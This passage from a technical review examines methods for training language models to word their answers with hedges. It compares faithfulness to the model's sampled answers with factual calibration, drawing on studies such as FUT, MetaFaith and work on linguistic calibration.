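The method leaves out the answer being scored because an answer never contradicts itself. If that answer counted, a name the model gives 1% of the time would get a confidence of at least 0.1 whenever it came up. With ten samples, leaving it out doesn't change the wording. Counting all ten would give confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the example, which lead to the same three hedges, and the hedges in every other row of the table would also stay the same.

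Sampling noise matters more. A name that the model gives 10% of the time will match none of nine other answers about 39% of the time, and it will then be labeled "impossible" in the training data.

The team tested two ways of adding the hedge. In FUT-interweave, another language model works the hedge into the answer, as in "It is likely that Alex van Warmerdam wrote the screenplay." In FUT-postfix, a template adds a short sentence at the end, as in "Alex van Warmerdam wrote the screenplay. It is likely." Generating both sets of training data took 15 hours, and training a model took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor.

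### Answering with a claim called impossible

The team based its table on *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), which combined 21 papers in which people gave numerical values to phrases such as "likely". The averages ran from 0.07 for "impossible" to 0.95 for "definite", with "perhaps" at 0.5. For 29 of the 35 phrases, the values differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Vogel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's values for "likely" ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, so some readers will take FUT's "likely" to mean a much higher probability than the 0.56 in the example.

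About half of the studies presented the phrases in a neutral context and a third in a medical one. It is useful for a patient to hear that a complication is unlikely. But when someone asks a trained OLMo2 13B who directed *Two of Us*, it replies, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This accurately reflects the model's low confidence, but it is a strange answer because it describes someone the user never mentioned as unlikely to be the director.

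Such replies are common. Of OLMo2 13B's 932 test answers on PopQA with FUT-interweave, 34% contained "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". If we also count "unlikely" and "somewhat doubtful", nearly three quarters of the answers were presented as more likely wrong than right. The doubt is reasonable, since the model got only about 22% of these questions right. But "impossible" is the wrong word for an answer that only failed to come up again in nine tries.

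The faithfulness score doesn't penalize this, because it requires a decisiveness near zero for an answer with a confidence near zero. When looking for contradictions, the judge model, GPT-5, is instructed to treat "It's highly improbable that A" as the claim A, not as a denial of A. The scoring needs this rule, but a user would take the answer as a denial.

A developer could choose better phrases. Eikema and colleagues tried a second table of hedges, from "highly improbable" through "maybe" to "definite", and got a cMFG of 0.80. Mixing the two tables at random gave the same score. The researchers also changed the examples in the judge's instructions to match the new hedges, so the test shows that a model can learn another vocabulary but doesn't show whether readers would interpret it as the judge does.

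### Why the relabelling leaves the answers alone

FUT should change how sure a model sounds without changing what it answers. Every hedged answer names the same person as the sample it came from, so the answers about *The Dress* still split 6, 3 and 1 after relabelling.

In general, let *f* be the procedure that adds a hedge, and let *n*(*y*) be the content of an answer *y*, ignoring any hedge. Adding a hedge doesn't change the content, so *n*(*f*(*y*)) = *n*(*y*) for every answer. Hedging answers sampled from the model therefore doesn't change how often each underlying answer comes up. The distribution of the hedged answers is the pushforward of the original distribution by *f*. The argument holds even if the hedges are wrong, for example if *f* calls every answer "certain".

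This argument covers the relabelled samples. Training then adjusts the model to make those samples as probable as possible. A model that reproduced their distribution perfectly would keep its old answers, but a real model reproduces it only approximately, for several reasons.

The model has to hedge on questions it never saw in training, without being given ten samples for each, so it has to have learned to predict how well its answers would agree. The rewriting model in FUT-interweave can also change an answer by mistake.

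The position of the hedge matters too. The original model only had to produce a name, but a model that starts with "It is likely that" produces the hedge before the name. To keep the 6–3–1 split, it would have to start with "likely" 60% of the time, "unlikely" 30% and "impossible" 10%, and then always give the name that goes with the hedge.

Putting the hedge before the answer can change the answer under greedy decoding, even if training worked perfectly. Suppose three of ten answers name one director and the other seven each name a different director. The trained model would start with "It is impossible that" 70% of the time, so greedy decoding would choose those words and then one of the seven rare names. The original model would probably have named the director who came up three times. FUT-postfix avoids this problem by naming the director before it hedges. It still called 27% of its answers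 "impossible", so this effect can't account for most of the "impossible" answers.

According to an appendix, the team also balanced the training data across ten levels of confidence so that no level would dominate. If it did so by discarding answers from the crowded levels, the remaining answers to a question would no longer have their original proportions. Dropping half of the "impossible" answers, for example, would turn a split of 60%, 30% and 10% into roughly 63%, 32% and 5%. This would complicate the pushforward argument, which assumes that every sample is kept.

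### Higher scores with an ordinary prompt

The table gives cMFG for the three models on PopQA and for the largest model on two other sets of trivia questions. The trained models received the plain prompt.

| Model and questions | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, uncertainty prompt | FUT-interweave | FUT-postfix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B, PopQA | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
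| OLMo2 13B, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| OLMo2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A model can score 0.75 by wording every answer as a 50/50 guess, so these scores alone don't prove that the hedges follow confidence. The paper's count of hedges is better evidence because it shows that OLMo2 13B varied its wording. If the model had assigned the same mix of hedges to answers at random, its cMFG on PopQA would have been about 0.63, assuming that each hedge sits at the middle of its range and that confidence is spread evenly. It scored 0.78, so it must have placed many of the hedges on suitable answers.

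Like the probes that Ghosh and colleagues tested, the trained model may partly have learned which kinds of question tend to produce varied answers. It scored similarly on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whose questions look quite different from PopQA's, so it probably didn't rely only on PopQA's fixed phrasing. But it could still have learned, more generally, which subjects are obscure.

A stricter test would compare different answers to the same question, and the paper prints a few. The hedges are in the right order for *Anything Else*. Asked several times who directed it, OLMo2 13B called Woody Allen "certain", "very likely" or "quite likely", and called a different name "almost impossible". For *Two of Us*, it called Bryan Elsley "unlikely" in two of the five printed samples, but gave David Burrows, who appears once, the slightly more confident "somewhat doubtful". The paper doesn't measure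 how often the hedges are in the right order within a question.

GPT-5 scored the hedges reliably by the team's standard. Across 100 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' own. But the researchers used values from the same meta-analysis as the hedge table, and GPT-5's instructions contained scored examples of several of those hedges. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how other people would read the hedges.

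The gains held with sampling instead of greedy decoding, which matters because many products sample their answers. OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 on PopQA with random sampling and 0.80 with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, here those that together make up 70% of the probability.

### Did the answers change?

Training lowered accuracy slightly. With the plain prompt, the untrained OLMo2 13B got 23.6% of PopQA, 44.7% of Natural Questions and 66.1% of TriviaQA right. FUT-interweave got 21.9%, 41.4% and 65.7%, and FUT-postfix got 23.1%, 41.1% and 64.9%. The paper reports losses of 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, though the smallest loss in its table is 0.4. The untrained model was more accurate with the uncertainty prompt than with the plain one, and compared with that higher baseline, the losses range from 1.8 to 6.9 points.

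In these figures, an answer counts as right if it contains the correct name anywhere. "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed Anything Else" would therefore count as right, even though it is false. The paper doesn't report how many of the answers counted as right had such a hedge.

To see whether the mix of answers had changed, the team drew 20 answers per PopQA question from the untrained model and 20 from the trained one, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share in each group. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares. It is zero if the two mixes are identical and one if they have no answer in common. Because even two sets of answers from the same model differ by chance, the team used the distance between two sets from the untrained model as a baseline. If a model's answers split 60–30–10, the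 distance between two sets of 20 would average about 0.16.

The trained models' answers were nearly as close to the untrained model's as that baseline was, and FUT-postfix changed the answers less than the uncertainty prompt did. Training therefore seems to have preserved most of the distribution of answers. The test could miss small shifts, because the grouping was rough. On ten questions that the team also grouped by hand, agreement between the two groupings averaged 0.48, where zero is chance and one is a perfect match. The paper calls the agreement high because a version of the measure that is not corrected for chance reached 0.96, but that version gives high scores too easily when most pairs of answers belong in different groups.

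### Which hedges still fail

With FUT-interweave, 50 of OLMo2 13B's 932 PopQA answers had a faithfulness score below 0.5, and 94 scored lower than the untrained model's answer to the same question. If both models' answers have the same confidence, those 94 must be hedged too much, because the untrained model's flat answers already sound as sure as possible and an answer that sounds too sure can't score lower than they do. About a quarter of the 94 said "very likely", which lowers the score of a perfectly stable answer by only about 0.15.

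FUT-postfix did worse by one measure, with 196 answers scoring below 0.5. About 141 of those ended in "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible". The paper's other figures suggest that most of these 141 scored badly for sounding too sure, rather than because the model had put such doubtful sentences after stable answers. An answer that scores below 0.5 for sounding too doubtful must have a confidence above 0.5, so an unhedged answer with the same confidence would score higher. But only about 21 of the 141 scored lower than the untrained model's answers, so the other 120 or so must have sounded too sure, unless the two models' confidence often differed.

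The judge is a likely cause of FUT-postfix's lower cMFG, perhaps as much as the model is. Every hedge in the judge's scored examples comes before the claim, so it may have treated "Bryan Elsley was the director. It is impossible." as a firm statement followed by a puzzling remark, or as a firm denial. A human reader might well have trouble with the same sentences. Eikema and colleagues suggest instead that woven-in hedges are easier to learn because they sound more natural.

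The team also trained a version of OLMo2 13B that gives a number instead of a hedge. A small network uses the model's internal representation of the question and answer to predict the answer's confidence. This version's cMFG was 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on each of the other two sets, only 0.01 to 0.03 above FUT-interweave, so putting confidence into words seems to lose little. On PopQA, about 1% of its predictions were at or below 0.1 and none were above 0.8. Large errors were rare, with only eight answers scoring below 0.5, but the predictions were too low for stable answers, and 120 answers scored lower than the untrained model's.

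Eikema and colleagues tested only short trivia answers. When Liu and colleagues trained other models with FUT for their 2026 paper, the hedges were least faithful where confidence was low and became repetitive in longer texts.

### Hedges based on a true-or-false check

A year before FUT, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, trained Google's Gemini 1.0 models in much the same way but measured confidence differently. They asked the model whether each of its sampled answers was true or false. Confidence was the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". They then adjusted these values to match how often the answers were right, using up to 2,000 questions with known answers. A table based on another survey was used to convert each adjusted value to a hedge.

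In the example about *The Dress*, FUT calls Pinter "unlikely" because few other samples name him. Chaudhry and colleagues would base the hedge on the probability the model assigns to Pinter being right, however often his name comes up. They also tested the hedges against correctness and found them well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, a set based on Natural Questions. Their study therefore measures factual calibration and doesn't show whether the hedges matched the variation in the models' answers.

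They excluded TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from training because the true-or-false check was poorly calibrated on it even after adjustment. A model that has learned a misconception may well label it true and may also repeat it in every sample, so neither the check nor agreement among samples protects much against such errors.

Their hedges could be as odd as FUT's. One example in their rewriting instructions turns "Delhi", given as the capital of India, into "It is impossible that it is Delhi." But their table uses "impossible" only for a confidence of 0.01 or less, while FUT's uses it up to 0.1.

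The two studies disagree about where to put the hedge. Chaudhry and colleagues found lower calibration error when the hedge came after the answer than when it came before or within it. They suggest that a hedge at the start influences which answer the model gives, the same difficulty FUT-interweave faces. They also scored the hedge separately from the answer, by looking up its value in the table, so a closing "impossible" could not be counted as a confident statement. That may explain why the hedge at the end did better in their study than in FUT, but the two studies used different models and scores, so their results don't settle which position is better.

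In a third version, proposed in 2025, Tao and colleagues sorted a model's semantic uncertainty into five levels, had a stronger model such as GPT-5 write responses at each level, and trained the original model on those responses. FUT can give each answer to a question a different hedge. Semantic entropy has only one value per question, so a hedge based on it would be the same whether the model answered van Warmerdam, Pinter or Verhoeven.

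Chaudhry and colleagues suggest training a model to hedge after it has learned to follow instructions but before it is trained on human preferences. Eikema and colleagues started from models at that point, so their results don't cover finished chatbots. Neither team tested whether the hedging lasts through preference training. In earlier studies, reward models scored hedged answers well below plain ones, so preference training could easily undo the hedging.

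## Whether a hedge should follow the model's answers or the facts

Suppose someone asks a model 20 times who wrote the screenplay for *The Dress*, and it names Harold Pinter every time. (The samples are made up, but the correct answer is Alex van Warmerdam.) "It was Harold Pinter" gets a perfect faithfulness score because none of the samples contradicts it. "It was possibly Harold Pinter", with a decisiveness of 0.4, scores only 0.4, even though it is less misleading and might prompt the reader to check. Training a model to raise this score would teach it to state its mistake firmly.

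The alternative is factual calibration, which means judging a hedge by the facts. Researchers have argued for each goal, and there is some evidence on how much the two differ.

### Two arguments for following the samples

Yona and colleagues argued for faithfulness in an appendix to the 2024 study. Their first argument compares the calibration of language models with calibration elsewhere in machine learning. A program that forecasts rain learns from records of whether it rained, and testers check its confidence against the same kind of record. A language model learns to predict the next token, but testers check its confidence against whether its claims are true, which is a different task. To hedge by the facts, the model would have to tell its true claims from its false ones, and models do this poorly in exactly the cases where a hedge matters most. A model that couldn't do it at all would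 have to hedge every answer equally, which would be useless. However, a model can in principle always access its intrinsic uncertainty.

This argument treats factual calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as a single ability. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, separates them. It gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A hedge is useful to a reader only if the model has some.

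Current models have some information about which of their answers are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues found that the spread of a model's sampled answers predicts its mistakes fairly well. Hedges based on that spread would differ from answer to answer, so a model that must hedge everything equally is an extreme case.

The second argument is a thought experiment about a model that was trained on text from conspiracy forums and is very confident in a false claim it absorbed. If its hedges were calibrated to the facts, it might write, "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent its confidence. Yona and colleagues regard this as a failure of truthfulness, in the sense of conveying one's inner state accurately. That kind of truthfulness would help a developer find out which conspiracy theories a model has absorbed, but it would do little for someone who asked a question and got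 a conspiracy theory as the answer.

The thought experiment also assumes that agreement among samples shows what the model "really" believes, but other measures can give a different result. Chaudhry and colleagues, for example, asked models whether their own answers were true or false. If a model repeats a claim in all 20 samples but gives "true" a probability of only 0.4, a hedge may not misrepresent anything.

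### Hallucinations as confident errors

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, which Yona and Geva wrote with Yossi Matias in 2026, argues more fully for faithfulness. It claims that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing what they don't know. The paper conjectures that this recognition is inherently hard to improve, so a model that must avoid every error will have to decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

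The paper estimates that loss using a standard measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.0. In the studies the paper reviews, most values for realistic factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

The paper then simulates 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and this share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

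The simulation counts errors as a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, so about 12% of the answers that users see would still be wrong. The number of correct answers lost by declining depends on the confidence distributions that the researchers chose, but it is large even when calibration is nearly perfect.

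The paper defines a hallucination as a *confident* error. If a model has 100 answers with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6, and 60 are right, declining to give any of them would lose the 60 right answers. Giving them all with a suitable hedge would keep those answers and turn the 40 errors into guesses that a user knows to check.

This is a good argument for hedging instead of declining, but not for choosing faithfulness over factual calibration. The example assumes that confidence matches accuracy, so the same hedge serves both goals. If only 30 of the 100 answers were right, a faithful "probably" would make them sound about twice as reliable as they are.

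A stronger argument for faithfulness is that it is more feasible, because matching the wording to the samples requires only information that the model's weights determine, whereas matching it to the facts requires information about the outside world. Training results such as those of Eikema and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to match its wording to its samples fairly well on short answers. Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that a model will learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure.

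According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, but most readers would take it to mean that the answer is probably true. The faithfulness score itself relies on this ordinary reading when it measures decisiveness. Unless users learn the paper's meaning, they will take a flat "It was Harold Pinter" as a claim about the film, not about how consistently the model gives that answer.

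The paper compares a faithful model to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes firm diagnoses from hypotheses. But patients also expect her firm diagnoses to be nearly always right. A doctor who always gave the same wrong diagnosis with complete confidence would be faithful in the paper's sense, but her patients would be right not to trust her.

The paper acknowledges this limit. It calls stable errors "honest mistakes", says that only more knowledge can fix them, and accepts that a confident error is still a hallucination even when it is faithful. It also considers the objection that models may contain a signal for truth that researchers haven't yet learned to read. If they do, hedges could follow that signal and warn readers about some stable errors. The paper is sceptical because existing probes for truth generalize poorly to new kinds of questions. Much of the disagreement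 therefore depends on how much a model's internals reveal about its mistakes beyond what its samples already show, which is an open empirical question.

### Wording that helps readers predict the truth

Someone who asks a model who wrote a film wants the correct name. Whether the model would give the same name again matters only as a clue to whether the name is correct. Zhou and colleagues found that people tend to rely on plainly worded answers, so a wrong answer stated without a hedge can do harm even if the model always gives it.

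In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) present a method for training models to write text that enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They call a model that does this linguistically calibrated. For example, someone might read a model's paragraph about *The Dress* and then estimate how likely it is that Pinter wrote the screenplay. Good wording would lead the reader to a probability that matches how often such claims are true.

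"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" first trained Llama 2 7B on passages that stated how sure it was of each claim, based on several passages it had written on the same subject. It then used reinforcement learning to reward text that helped a simulated reader make forecasts that scored well against known answers. The first step resembles training on hedged samples, but the second ultimately judges the hedges by the facts.

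Such a reward needs a scoring rule that favours accurate probabilities, for example the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the actual outcome. Suppose 60% of a group of answers are right. If the wording leads readers to give each answer a 0.9 probability of being right, the average score is 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1, or about −0.98. At a probability of 0.6, it is about −0.67, which is the best possible average. The model therefore scores best with wording that readers take to mean 60%.

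In tests with simulated and human readers, the trained model was better calibrated than models tuned only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The benefit carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

A model trained this way could learn to hedge its answers about obscure screenwriters if those answers were often wrong, even when they never varied. But it couldn't pick out a single misconception on a subject where its stable answers are nearly always right. The method also needs questions with known answers, whereas a developer can train for faithfulness using only the model's own samples. Those samples go out of date whenever further training changes the model, so the developer would have to draw new ones.

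### Does one kind of calibration harm the other?

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested how closely the two kinds of calibration are related. For each of their 16 models, they correlated cMFG across tasks with two measures of factual calibration, both of which are better when lower. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

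Of the 32 correlations in their table, 16 are 0.25 or larger in size, although they describe the correlations as weak to moderate and most as below 0.25. Fifteen of the 16 are positive, which means that a model's wording tended to match its samples better on tasks where the samples were a worse guide to the facts. This isn't strong evidence of a conflict, because half of the 16 come from the four versions of Tülu 3, some of which have cMFG scores low enough to suggest a scoring fault.

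The comparison also doesn't test whether the hedges matched the facts, which is what matters most to a reader. Both factual measures use the confidence estimated from repeated answers and ignore the wording, so they show only whether the samples matched the facts.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether methods designed for factual calibration improve faithfulness. They used four models and four sets of questions, with a basic request to hedge. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single number fitted to questions with known answers, raised cMFG in eight of the 16 tests and lowered it in five. The other two methods seemed to do great damage:

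- Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) estimates uncertainty while giving less weight to irrelevant words. With SAR, cMFG fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.17.
- Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) has the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. With FaR, cMFG was between 0.17 and 0.29.

The paper concludes that these methods harm faithful calibration. But its description of the test doesn't specify which number served as the model's confidence, and that choice could account for the whole drop. SAR estimates uncertainty and doesn't rewrite the answer, so it is hard to see how it could have made the hedges worse.

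Suppose a model states an answer without hedging, and 18 of its 20 samples agree with it. The answer has a decisiveness of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, so it scores 0.9. If a different method of estimating confidence gives 0.1, the same answer scores 0.1, even though the wording and the samples haven't changed.

In the paper's side experiment with other measures of confidence, cMFG fell as low as 0.01. The appendix defines one of these measures as one minus the probability of the answer's text, which rises as the model becomes *less* sure. The same software calculated SAR. If the team used such values as confidence without reversing them, stable answers stated without a hedge would have received some of the lowest scores.

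The size of the drop also suggests a measurement problem, since 30 of the 32 scores for SAR and FaR are below the cMFG floor of about 0.25. FaR does change the prompt, so it may have changed the hedges too. To find out, the team would need to measure confidence from repeated answers both with and without FaR. Until then, the result is poor evidence that factual calibration harms faithfulness.

### What ordinary hedges reveal about mistakes

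The hedges that models add without being asked are a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, five open models left 75.3% of their wrong answers unhedged, with rates from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 11.1% of their right answers, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Those hedging rates explain the low AUROC. If we pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, only the wrong one will have a hedge about 22% of the time, and only the right one about 8% of the time. In the other 70% of pairs, both answers have a hedge or neither does, so the reader can't use hedging to tell which answer is wrong.

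Half of the prompts were designed to lack essential information, such as the name of a chief whose tribe the model had to identify. Hedges were about equally uninformative on the complete and incomplete prompts. The reported rates imply an AUROC of about 0.57 for the complete prompts and 0.55 for the incomplete ones. The raters grouped "likely" with plain statements, so some answers counted as unhedged sounded a little cautious.

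Each model answered each prompt only once, at temperature 0, and the team did not run the repeated-question test it had planned, so the study compares hedges with the facts but not with repeated samples. Some of the unhedged wrong answers may have been stable misconceptions, which a faithful model would also state without a hedge. Others might have changed if the question had been repeated, and a faithful model would have hedged those. We can't tell from this study how many of the errors were of each kind.

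### When one hedge can serve both goals

The same hedge matches both the model's answers and the facts when the share of samples that agree on an answer equals how often answers with that much agreement are right. The figures in this table are made up.

| Samples that agree | Right answers out of 100 such cases | Faithful decisiveness | Factually calibrated decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
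| 12 of 20 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 of 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

How often real models resemble the first row depends partly on their training. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites evidence that models are well calibrated after their initial training on text and become overconfident during later training. If that overconfidence makes wrong answers more consistent, hedges that follow the model's answers will match the facts less well, and a finished chatbot will look more like the third row.

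Even so, current models hedge so rarely that pursuing either goal would often improve them in the same way. In the PopQA test by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's samples separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its ordinary wording did, so hedges that followed the samples would have been a much better guide to the facts. But on SimpleQA, hedges written on request did better than the samples, so making them follow the samples more closely might have made them less useful.

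A developer can also combine the two signals. Suppose answers on which all 20 samples agree are right 80% of the time, and answers on which 12 agree are right 45% of the time. The model could word the first group at a decisiveness of 0.8 and the second at 0.45. Its more stable answers would still sound surer, and its stated confidence would match its accuracy on average. The faithfulness scores would be 0.80 and 0.85, a modest loss in exchange for wording that readers can take literally.

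This adjustment wouldn't single out the Pinter error. If the samples agree on each of 100 answers and 80 of those answers are right, all 100 would get the same "very likely". That is still better than calling them all certain, but a reader couldn't tell which 20 are wrong.

A response could also express the two kinds of confidence separately, as in "I consistently get Harold Pinter, but I'm often wrong about who wrote little-known films." *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* similarly argues that a single number isn't enough and that a hedge should reflect why the model is unsure. The faithfulness score would penalize the Pinter sentence, because its decisiveness would probably be rated low even though the samples all agree. Sentences like this would be tedious to read after every fact, so a product might use them only for subjects on which the model is known to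 repeat the same wrong answers.

The distinction still matters when a model can look things up. The 2026 paper argues that a model aware of its own uncertainty can search when it is unsure and answer directly when it isn't. That would work when its samples split 12 to 8. But if all 20 samples name Pinter, the model would answer without searching, and it might discount a web page naming van Warmerdam even if it saw one. A warning based on the model's past mistakes about obscure films could prompt it to check.
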